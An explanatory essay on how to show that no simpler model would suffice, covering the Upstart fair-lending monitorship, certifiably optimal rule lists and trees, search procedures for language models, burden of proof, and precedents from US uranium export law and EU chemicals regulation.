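American courts and agencies have argued for decades about how good an alternative must be in discrimination cases, which compare alternatives by how much they discriminate instead of how simple they are. A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same criteria to everyone but puts a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, at a disadvantage. The plaintiff must first show that the practice causes the disparity. The business can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with less disparity between groups. If "simpler" replaced "less discriminatory", this last step would be a sufficiency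 rule with the burden of proof on the objector.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute over how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform. In 1989 the Supreme Court adopted the view that it must be "equally effective", which, read literally, is a relative bar with no margin. Two years later Congress restored the law as it stood the day before that decision, but that law was also unclear. Procedures for bank examiners have used "approximately equally effective", which implies a margin without stating one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected "equally effective" in 2013 and required only that the alternative serve the business's interest, which is closer to an absolute bar.

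Black and colleagues argue that less discriminatory models almost always exist, even under the strictest wording. Two models can both be right about 80% of applicants but make mistakes about different people, so one may approve many more women. Finding such a model takes a deliberate search, which they would require companies to carry out before deployment. They count two models as equally accurate if their accuracy differs by less than some small threshold, so they also need a margin. The longest public dispute over how to set one took place at a lender.

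### The Upstart case

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what rate. Its model uses unusual data, including applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

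The monitor found no evidence that any single input was standing in for race. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the agreed method required the monitor to look for alternatives. It tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings, looking for models that reduced the disparity without predicting much worse.

The monitor defined "much worse" using Upstart's own error score, which combines the risk that borrowers default with the risk that they repay early. Lower scores are better. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, explains that Upstart divides its loan records into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The scores vary from part to part, and the monitor calculated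 that the average over five parts had a standard error of 10 points, so a new average from similar data would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported one. The monitor called this range the Uncertainty Interval. If an alternative's average error fell within it, the monitor presumed that the alternative would meet Upstart's business needs as well as the existing model did.

Two of the alternatives received the closest attention:

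| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every group's approval ratio to at least 90%, but its error was outside the interval. Model 2 reduced the disparity by less, but its error was well inside the interval. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so recommending a replacement for the old one no longer made sense. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the method to future updates.

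Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 90% threshold for starting a search, but refused the Uncertainty Interval. To compare two models directly, Upstart trains and tests both on the same parts of the data, takes at least 15 differences between their scores, and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. The two sides had not agreed on how good a simpler model has to be when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

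Upstart had a strong statistical case. Suppose its model has errors of 100, 120 and 140 on three parts of the data, and an alternative has errors of 105, 125 and 145. The averages are 120 and 125, and the standard error of the first is about 11.5, so the monitor's method would accept the alternative. But the alternative is five points worse on all three parts. The errors vary because some groups of loans are harder to predict, which affects both models equally.

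The monitor argued that by deploying a model with an uncertain error, Upstart had implicitly accepted any result within the likely range. This doesn't quite follow, because an investor who accepts that a fund may do better or worse than its average return hasn't agreed to a fund with a lower average. The width of the interval also depends on how much testing Upstart does. When the monitor used 15 parts instead of five, it calculated an interval of about 5 points, which it thought was probably too narrow, and Model 2 only just fell inside. With enough data, the interval would shrink almost to nothing, and the monitor's method would come close to requiring a simpler model to match the deployed model's performance.

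Upstart also had commercial reasons. It depends on money from lenders and investors, who it argued are highly sensitive to accuracy. They would lose money directly from worse predictions, and if the losses continued they could take their money elsewhere.

The monitor's best argument was that Upstart's method can show that a difference is real without showing that it matters. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. This is suggestive, but the monitor had to use a simplified version of Upstart's model, and it chose the alternative's variables partly using later data, including the loans it then tested on.

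Model 2 was also as good as Upstart's model at predicting defaults alone. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit wrongly assumed that Upstart's model was exactly right about every borrower, and it left out good borrowers whom Upstart had turned away. Some other lenders don't rebuild a model until its performance has deteriorated by more than 5%, and such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller drop rules out a less discriminatory model.

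Upstart measured the difference better than the monitor did, but it left out the margin. The monitor recognized that a margin was necessary but derived it from the noise in the data, which has little to do with how much accuracy a lender can acceptably lose. A non-inferiority test would combine Upstart's paired comparison with a margin based on consequences. Upstart already used a small margin of this kind for its own decisions, typically requiring a new model to improve the error score by at least one point because smaller gains didn't justify the cost of an update. Model 2's shortfall of 4.8 points would exceed that margin, so the case for Model 2 depends on whether lenders and investors would have noticed the difference, and the evidence on that is mixed.

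Relman Colfax conceded that a court might require equal accuracy and that there was no single right answer. But it warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model, and that even an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The warning also applies to a sufficiency rule. A developer could carefully test dozens of interpretable or smaller models, but if each had to match the capable model exactly, the testing would almost never change what the developer deployed.

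The monitor had also asked regulators to explain when an alternative is good enough. Federal agencies have since moved to abandon the disparate-impact doctrine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the main federal law against discrimination in lending does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. HUD (2026) has proposed removing its own regulation and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on lending. It may get the chance, because two groups sued the CFPB in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending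 Protections*. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, is representing them.

### Bars with several measures

Upstart and the monitor argued mostly about one average score. An average can hide more important differences, so a careful standard has several parts.

Rare but severe errors show most clearly why a margin on overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a hospital uses AI to check prescriptions, and a frontier model approves a dangerous combination of drugs once in every 1,000 prescriptions while a small model does so three times. The difference is only a fifth of a percentage point, which is within any reasonable margin on overall accuracy, but over 100,000 prescriptions it means 300 dangerous approvals instead of 100. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit for these errors, set either as a rate or as a ratio to the frontier model's rate. Even a margin of half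 a percentage point would be far too generous, since it would allow the small model six times as many dangerous approvals as the frontier model.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous approvals is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 prescriptions with no dangerous approvals. They can save work by collecting prescriptions that pharmacists already know to be dangerous and testing how many the model misses, provided they also know how common such prescriptions are.

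Averages can also hide poor results for a subgroup. If a small model matches the frontier model for 90% of patients and is 15 points worse for the other 10%, it loses only 1.5 points overall and passes a three-point test. To prevent this sort of result, the Upstart monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or helped one group while predicting risk meaningfully less accurately for another. Testing each subgroup requires much more data. In the earlier example, a five-point margin took 1,120 tasks per model, so testing a subgroup that makes up 10% of cases would take about 11,200 randomly chosen tasks, unless testers deliberately collect more cases from that group.

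Each additional requirement makes a simpler model less likely to pass, even if it is adequate. If an adequate model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Testers can compensate with larger samples, but they can do less about a company that adds requirements until only its preferred model qualifies. For this reason, Black and colleagues would make companies justify their definition of good performance. A hospital can easily justify a separate requirement for how often a prescription checker approves dangerous prescriptions, but it might struggle to justify requiring the checker to write elegant prose.

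Finally, a model that passes today may fail when conditions change. Borrowers behave differently in a recession, and a hospital may start treating different patients. The Upstart experiment suggests that a complex model's advantage on old data can almost disappear on new data. That advantage could also grow if the simpler model relies on a pattern that stops holding. Testers should therefore include data from after the training period and repeat the comparison after deployment.

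A relative bar can mislead when conditions change. Suppose the frontier model's score falls from 92% to 84% and the small model's falls from 90% to 83%. The gap has narrowed from two points to one, so the small model looks more clearly sufficient than before. But if the task needs 88%, neither model is good enough any longer, and only an absolute bar would show this.

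## How to show that no simpler model would do

To prove that a capable model is necessary, a developer has to rule out every simpler model in the comparison set, because a single adequate one would disprove the claim. For some kinds of small interpretable models, a computer can prove that none is adequate. Nobody can do this for language models, so the developer has to search for an adequate simpler model, and how strongly a failed search supports the claim depends on how good the search was.

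### Proofs for rule lists and decision trees

The three-rule alternative to COMPAS came out of an attempt to answer this question for one kind of model. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wondered whether there was really no transparent model that could predict reoffending accurately enough. Their algorithm, CORELS, finds the best list of if-then rules for a set of training data and proves that no other list is better. It gives each list $d$ a score, with lower scores being better:

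$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K.$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

CORELS builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. The first rule that fits a case decides it, so a rule added further down cannot undo an earlier mistake. The mistakes made by the first few rules, plus the penalty for those rules, are therefore the minimum score for every list that begins with them. If this minimum is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards all of those lists without checking each one. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound.

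Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 320 of 1,000 cases wrong, which gives it a score of 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. CORELS then tries two other opening rules, which already get 340 cases wrong. Any list that starts with these two rules must score at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, so none of them can be better than the best list so far. If there are 200 candidate rules, this one comparison eliminates 39,006 lists of four rules and about 7.6 million lists of five.

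Once CORELS has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is optimal. In tests with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, it usually found the best list within seconds but took up to about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to trees, with an algorithm called GOSDT. A partly grown tree has some finished leaves and some that the algorithm may still split. GOSDT adds up the mistakes in the finished leaves, the fewest mistakes the unfinished part could make, and the penalty for the number of leaves. If the total is already too high, it discards the tree. Many trees divide the data into the same subsets, so GOSDT also stores its results for each subset and reuses them.

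### What a certificate covers

A certificate of this kind proves less than the claim that no simple model would do, partly because it applies to the penalised score, while a sufficiency rule sets a required level of performance. If the best possible score is 0.35 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a list with $K$ rules must have an error rate of at least $0.35 - 0.01K$. No three-rule list can have an error rate below 32%, but the certificate doesn't rule out a ten-rule list with 25% error. A developer who has to rule out ten-rule lists with 28% error must run the search again with a smaller penalty, which takes longer because the algorithm can discard less.

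The certificate also applies to only one class of models. CORELS searches only lists made from rules supplied in advance, so its proof doesn't cover points scores, most trees or any rule that was not supplied. Even a small change in how the data are prepared can change the result. To save time, some tree algorithms test splits of a numerical variable only between neighbouring cases with different outcomes. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shortcut lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Three algorithms found the same two figures, each with a valid proof. If the bar were 93%, a developer who used the shortcut could truthfully present a proof that none of the trees searched reached it, even though a tree excluded by the shortcut did.

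A further gap is that the certificate describes the training data, while the rule is about future cases. A standard statistical result helps here. If a class contains a finite number of models, $|\mathcal F|$, and testers have $n$ independent cases, then with probability $1-\alpha$ every model in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\geq\; \text{training error} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F| + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

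With 20 yes-or-no variables there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four or less, or at most $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ if trees whose leaves give different answers count separately. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the last term is about 5.4 percentage points. So if GOSDT proves that the best of these trees gets 84% of the training cases right, it is very unlikely that any of them would get more than about 89.4% of future cases right, which is below a 90% requirement. This assumes that future cases come from the same population and that nobody chose the variables after looking at the data.

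The training data can also limit how well a black box can do. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them reoffended. A model that sees only those records must give all 100 the same answer, so it gets at least 40 wrong. CORELS uses these unavoidable mistakes to discard rule lists sooner, but the same mistakes limit every model with the same inputs. If they add up to 30% of a data set and the best rule list gets 32% wrong, a black box can beat the list by at most two points on that data. A regulator that requires a black box to beat the simpler model by more than two points could reject it before anyone trained it. This works only when many people share the same record, which becomes rare as the number of variables grows.

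### Listing every good tree

When the bar includes several measures, checking only the most accurate tree is not enough, because it might fail a limit on dangerous errors that a slightly less accurate tree would meet. The set of all models in a class whose error is close to the best is called the Rashomon set.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list the whole set for trees of this kind, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds the lowest score, which is the best, then keeps every tree that scores at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times that. If the best score is 0.20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, it keeps trees that score up to 0.21. The search works like GOSDT's, except that it discards a group of trees only if none of them could score within this limit.

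To use the list for a sufficiency rule, testers would set the limit high enough to include every tree that could meet the overall accuracy requirement. They could then check each tree against the other requirements, such as accuracy for each subgroup. If none passes, no tree in the class is good enough on that data.

The list can be extremely long. For the COMPAS data, one setting produced about $10^{12}$ trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that produces the trees in order, starting with the best, so testers can stop at the first tree that meets all their requirements. The algorithm was also up to about 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

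Both algorithms need yes-or-no variables, so someone has to turn age or income into a set of cut-off points first. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, removed that step. Their algorithm can consider every possible cut-off in the data, and they showed that a coarse choice of cut-offs can miss many good trees. They gave each exact search up to 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory, and also tested faster versions that may miss some trees. These are the average times for trees of depth five:

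| Data set | Possible cut-offs | Exact search | A fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 279 | 23 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Churn | 16,400 | 72 hours | 9 seconds |
| Adult | 27,237 | 39 hours | 5 minutes |
| Credit | 174,581 | did not finish | 66 seconds |

Across 20 data sets, this approximation found at least 94.5% of the good trees on average, and usually all of them. That is excellent for finding an adequate tree, but it isn't enough to prove that none exists, because the approximation might have missed the only adequate one.

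### When many methods perform alike

Before starting a long search, it would help to know whether an adequate simple model is likely to exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed a measure for this, the Rashomon ratio:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{\mathcal V(\text{models in } \mathcal F \text{ with error within } \theta \text{ of the best})}{\mathcal V(\mathcal F)}.$$

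$\mathcal F$ is a class of models, $\theta$ is the extra error allowed, and $\mathcal V$ measures the size of a set. For a finite class, $\mathcal V$ can be the number of models. If 1,000 of 100,000 models are nearly as good as the best, the ratio is 1%.

The reasoning is that if good models are common in a large class, some of them are probably simple. Suppose the class contains 500 simple models, placed at random. If 1% of the models in the class are good, the chance that none of the 500 is good is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If 0.01% are good, the chance is about 95%. Semenova and colleagues prove a similar theorem but acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. They also give conditions under which the conclusion holds without random sampling, mainly that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly.

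The ratio is usually hard to calculate, so they suggest a rule of thumb. If many different machine-learning methods perform about equally well on a data set without overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data that won't recur), the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth looking for a simple model. Running five standard methods takes much less work than searching for the best possible points score. If logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network all get between 80% and 81% right, a developer has little justification for not looking for a simple model.

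The rule of thumb can justify searching for a simpler model, but it can't replace the search. In the experiments behind it, methods tended to perform alike on data sets with large Rashomon sets. Applying the rule means inferring a large set from similar performance, which could have other causes. A difference in performance doesn't show that simple models are inadequate either, since the standard methods may just be bad at finding good ones.

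### Hard searches and misleading scores

Developers may object that an exhaustive search is impossible. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examined this objection for less discriminatory alternatives and proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even for a company that knows everything about its applicants. This means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

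They don't think this excuses companies from searching. Finding the very best alternative is difficult, but they show that a company with full information can efficiently get as close to the best as it likes. If an alternative counts only when it is better by some minimum amount, then once a company is within that amount of the best, a better search could not find one that counts. They also tried a crude method, retraining a model 100 times on random samples of the data and picking the least discriminatory version. On a large data set about incomes, this reduced the disparity for all three types of model they tested, and it made the random forests' predictions slightly more useful. On a much smaller credit data set, they found no reliable improvement.

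Their reassurance applies only partly to a search for simpler models. Finding the best decision tree is also NP-hard, and Lin and colleagues note that no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the best tree in every case. The evidence that hardness seldom matters for small trees comes from practice, where algorithms such as GOSDT finish on many real data sets.

Laufer and colleagues found a more awkward problem with judging an alternative once it has been found. As long as no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one data set and shows no disparity on another. The rule accepts only the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. It passes both tests but is useless for the next applicant. No court would accept this rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary models that partly memorise their training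 data.

They conclude that whether an alternative is acceptable depends on how well people can reasonably expect it to perform on new cases, which scores on existing data cannot settle. Those scores are a fair guide when two models belong to the same class, but comparing models from different classes also requires a judgement about how likely each is to have memorised the data. In the interpretability version of a sufficiency rule, the two models nearly always belong to different classes, which usually favours the simpler one. A nine-variable points score has little room to memorise anything, so if it matches a neural network on old data, there is less reason to fear that its performance will collapse on new data. This reasoning does not extend to small language models, which can still memorise the answers to a public benchmark.

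### Comparison sets without limits

Proof faces a more fundamental obstacle if the comparison set includes every possible program. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a contradiction) can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output. Infinitely many programs are the shortest for their output, so any one system can prove this for almost none of them.

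Suppose a formal system could prove, for each of infinitely many programs, that it is the shortest program that produces its output. Some of those programs would be longer than a billion characters. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that a program longer than a billion characters is the shortest for its output, then runs that program and prints the same output. The searching program needs only a few thousand characters, so the long program was not the shortest, and the system has proved something false.

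The theorem concerns exact outputs and program length, so it does not apply directly to a rule that asks for 90% accuracy. But it does show a problem with broad wording. The test in Rudin's later proposal is whether an interpretable model "can be constructed", and if that meant any program at all, no general method could supply the proof. A proof about trees of depth four with 20 variables is still possible in principle, because the class is finite and each tree gives an answer after at most four questions, so a computer can check them all. The same is true of any finite list of models with a time limit for each task. A drafter who wants proof therefore has to limit the comparison set, for example by naming the model classes, their maximum size and the inputs they may use.

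### Estimating from small models

When training the models is too expensive, it may be possible to estimate how well they would perform. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for plaintiffs in AI discrimination cases, who can seldom afford to train an alternative to a large commercial system.

The method estimates a frontier, which is the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can reach at each level of disparity between two groups. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for it. As models grow and get more training data, the frontier moves down by a predictable amount but keeps its shape. The claimant trains small models with different trade-offs between error and disparity, uses them to estimate the formula's seven constants, then enters the disputed model's size. If that model lies well above the frontier,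 a better one was possible. In principle, the claimant could estimate the constants with as few as seven small models, but would also need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data its developer used.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. Group membership must be statistically independent of the other inputs, which it rarely is in hiring or lending, and must affect the outcome in one simple way. The best trainable model must also fall short of the ideal one by the same amount whatever data it learns from. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 synthetic cases with small neural networks. They dropped the independence assumption, and the formula still matched the results well for networks of several sizes. They varied only network size, not the amount of data, and found that quite different constants could fit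 the same results. Someone who trained only seven models would have no results left to check the fit.

The method also cannot show that no better model exists, though it can support the claim that one does. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error of the best models, and the small models that a claimant trains may not be the best of their size, so the estimate may understate how good an alternative could be.

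For a sufficiency rule, a simpler version of the idea could still save a lot of work. Suppose tests on small language models suggest that the error rate on a task is about $6 + 14/\sqrt{N}$ percent, where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. A model with 4 billion weights would get 13% wrong, and one with 16 billion would get 9.5% wrong. If the rule allows at most 10% errors, the smallest adequate model should have about 12 billion weights, so a developer who proposes one with 400 billion should first test models with around 12 to 16 billion. A direct test is needed because the formula gives only an estimate.

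### A procedure for language models

No algorithm can discard whole groups of language models the way CORELS discards rule lists, because two models that differ only in their final week of training can behave differently, and so can the same model given two different prompts. A developer can show at most that a reasonable search found no simpler model that would do. That result has some value as evidence if the developer settles four things before seeing any results.

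The list of candidates should name specific models, ranked on the chosen scale, and be fixed on a given date. It should include models only slightly below the capable one, because these are the most likely to pass, as well as small models trained for the task or a similar one.

Every candidate model should get the same elicitation budget, such as 100 configurations and three days of an engineer's time. Using the same prompt for every candidate favours the capable model, because the developer has probably spent months adjusting the prompt to it. A small model may need fine-tuning or a task divided into steps. Any tools or repeated attempts it gets count towards its rank.

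Testers need to choose the best configuration on one set of tasks and score it on another set that nobody has used for tuning. Suppose 20 configurations of a small model all have a true success rate of 88%. On 400 tasks, the best of them will score about 91% by luck alone. A tester who reported that figure could declare an inadequate model sufficient. Testing the winner once on new tasks removes this bias. Someone other than the developer should keep the second set, and its tasks should never have been published, since a model may have seen published ones in training.

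**The stopping rule.** An engineer can always try one more prompt. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, worked out when a company may stop retraining a model in search of a less discriminatory version, and suggested that the method could also certify that someone had searched hard enough for a strong baseline. It requires each attempt to be an independent random draw from a procedure fixed in advance. After $t$ attempts (for $t$ above one), the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

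$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}.$$

This limit holds throughout the search with probability $1-\delta$, so the tester can check it after every attempt and stop at any time. If $\delta$ is 5%, the limit is about 7.4% after 100 attempts and 1% after 1,000. Multiplying it by the largest possible improvement gives a limit on the expected gain. For example, if the best configuration after 100 attempts fails 12% of the tasks, the next attempt will gain at most 0.9 percentage points on average. The tester stops when this figure is too small to justify another attempt.

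The limit is cautious. In tests on public data sets, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only attempts generated by the same procedure. If a tester draws 1,000 random wordings of one instruction, the formula may show that another wording is unlikely to help, but fine-tuning might still raise the score by ten points. The procedure should therefore draw from every method a competent engineer would try, including fine-tuning and tools.

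### Searching upward or downward

Testers can start with the simplest candidate and work up until one meets the required standard, or start with the most capable and work down until one fails. If the standard is fixed, an upward search may finish without anyone running the capable model.

An upward search is more likely than a downward one to pass a model that isn't good enough. Suppose the eight simplest candidates are all inadequate and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 34%. To keep the total risk at 5%, testers could lower each candidate's chance of passing by luck to about 0.6%, but that takes roughly 80% more tasks per candidate. A downward search can approve an inadequate model only if the first inadequate one it reaches passes by luck, and the chance of that is 5% however long the list is.

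But a downward search can easily stop too soon. An adequate model can fail its test by bad luck, which ends the search. The method also works only if performance falls steadily with rank. If a general model with 30 billion weights fails, testers who stop there never try the 8-billion-weight model that a hospital has trained on its own records, which might have passed. The rule requires every simpler model in the comparison set to fall short, and a search that stops at the first failure leaves the models below it untested. Developers can use a downward search on the tuning tasks to see roughly where performance drops, but for the formal test they should work upward through the whole list.

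If no candidate passes, the developer still has to show that each one is insufficient, since some results may be undetermined. A longer list of candidates makes this harder. If eight candidates are all inadequate and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, the developer has only about a 17% chance of ruling out all eight on the first try. The undetermined candidates will mostly be those just below the passing threshold, and the developer can test these on more tasks. A longer list does not increase the risk of falsely claiming that none suffices. That claim is false only if at least one candidate is adequate, and a test with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling that candidate out.

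## Who must prove it, and for how long the proof holds

When a test is inconclusive, whether the capable model is deployed depends on who has the burden of proof. The earlier 100-task test had an 18% chance of showing that an adequate small model was within five points of the frontier model, about a 1% chance of wrongly showing the opposite, and an 81% chance of showing neither. The company could therefore deploy the frontier model about 82% of the time if an objector had to prove that the small model suffices, but only about 1% of the time if the company had to prove that the small model falls short.

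A larger test would narrow this gap, but whoever bears the burden of proof usually has to pay for the test. The choice of who bears the burden therefore also affects how much evidence is collected.

### Deployer, regulator or challenger

The deployer knows the task and has the data, so it can run the comparison most easily. But it wants to use the capable model, and it may do so if the search for a simpler one fails.

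A regulator has no such interest, but it often lacks the facts. EU chemicals law requires authorities to prove that a general restriction on a substance is necessary. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argues that they have struggled to do this and so have granted excessive exceptions, such as a very long transition period for cosmetics in a proposed restriction on microplastics.

Challengers differ in motive and means. A rejected loan applicant has a motive to find a better model but seldom has the data or money to build one. A company that sells simpler models has the expertise but may not want to offend a deployer that could become a customer.

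Lawmakers can divide the work among all three. Two laws do this in different ways, and both have been in force long enough that some of the consequences are known.

### The uranium export law

Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many were built to run on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope U-235. Thieves or governments could divert this material to make nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s the United States exported about 1,200 kilograms of it a year.

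In 1992 Congress restricted these exports through an amendment named after its chief sponsor, Charles Schumer. Under the text in Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license an export for a research or test reactor only if it determines that:

- no less enriched alternative "can be used in the reactor";
- the recipient has promised to switch whenever an alternative can be used there;
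- the US government is actively developing an alternative for that reactor.

The conditions cover fuel and targets, the pieces of uranium that operators irradiate to make isotopes. An alternative must be below 20% enrichment. It counts as usable only if a Department of Energy conversion programme has qualified it and it allows "the large majority" of the reactor's experiments and isotope production without a large percentage increase in total operating cost.

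Under this sufficiency rule, the only alternatives that count are fuels the programme has qualified, so nobody has to prove that no suitable fuel could ever exist. The rule allows some loss of performance, but Congress did not specify how much. If the regulator cannot make the required findings, the export does not go ahead. Slow qualification would still help the applicant, because a promising fuel cannot block a licence until it is qualified. The third condition guards against this by stopping exports if the government gives up on developing an alternative.

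It is hard to say how much the law achieved by itself. Governments had been trying to convert reactors since the late 1970s, according to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), and the law covered only American exports. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Academies found 74 civilian research reactors, eight of them in the United States, still using or planning to use highly enriched fuel, and that conversion had proved much harder than expected. Some reactors had no low-enriched fuel that could give them similar neutrons, so a promise to switch would have no effect on them until someone developed one.

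### The exemption for medical isotopes

In 2005 Congress passed a disputed exemption for uranium that Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands used to make medical isotopes. Amlin's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules* reports that Senator Richard Burr, who proposed it, called it the only way to guarantee a stable uranium supply to foreign producers of drugs that diagnose and treat heart disease and cancer. A speaker who supported the exemption, quoted in Vote Smart's *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, said an interruption in Canadian supplies had already forced doctors to ration these drugs.

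Schumer and Senator Jon Kyl replied that the exemption would put more weapons-grade uranium into circulation, and that the existing rules had never delayed the supply of isotopes. Argonne had found low-enriched uranium an acceptable replacement, but some producers were reluctant to pay for the change. The Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep the 1992 rule. A committee reconciling the Senate and House bills adopted Burr's version anyway, and both chambers passed it.

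In 1992 doubt about alternatives had counted against the exporter, and the exemption reversed this. Under *42 USC 2160d* as codified, producers in the five countries no longer had to show that they lacked a usable low-enriched target or promise to adopt one. The reactor still had to use low-enriched fuel or have an agreement to convert. Exports could continue until the Energy Secretary certified that commercial producers could meet American demand without highly enriched uranium, with no harm to supply and an average cost increase below 10%.

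A further Act, in force from January 2013, banned the exports after seven years unless the Energy Secretary certified that supplies were still too short. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2020) announced such a certification in January 2020, which postponed the ban by up to two years. All four major foreign producers were using low-enriched targets by late 2021, according to NPPP (2021), a non-proliferation project at the University of Texas. The government then certified that supplies were sufficient, with effect from 2 January 2022 (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2021). The last export licence for isotope production dated from April 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021).

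The shortage in 2020 supports Burr's view that supply was fragile. But the exemption may have prolonged that fragility by removing the producers' obligation to switch to low-enriched uranium. The 1992 rule already let a producer import highly enriched uranium if it had no usable alternative, so the exemption mainly benefited producers that had an alternative, or soon would, and didn't want to pay for it. Producers completed the switch after Congress set a date, which suggests that the deadline helped, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

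### REACH and the lead pigments

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, puts the burden of proof on the company. Once the EU adds a very hazardous substance to its authorisation list, companies need permission to use or sell it after a "sunset date". If they can show that they control the risk adequately, they get permission whether or not an alternative exists. Otherwise, under Article 60(4), the European Commission may authorise a use only if its social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advise the Commission, one on risks and the other on economics and alternatives.

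The leading case concerned two lead chromate pigments, which can cause cancer and harm reproduction. Manufacturers used them in plastics, road markings and paint for steel bridges. In 2013 a supplier, DCC Maastricht, applied to keep selling them for six uses. Other paint producers and their customers replied that substitutes were already on the market, and one EU country had banned the pigments in road markings 20 years earlier. The Commission authorised all six uses in 2016, but only where no other pigment could perform as needed. It also told the buyers to submit detailed proof of their need the following year.

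Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in case T-837/16. The court ruled that if it remains uncertain whether alternatives are lacking, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot receive authorisation (quoted in the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives*, 2020). Neither the Commission nor a rival has to prove that a substitute exists. The Commission also may not grant authorisation first and ask for the missing evidence at a later review, as ClientEarth's *A fresh coat of paint on the analysis of alternatives* (2019) explains.

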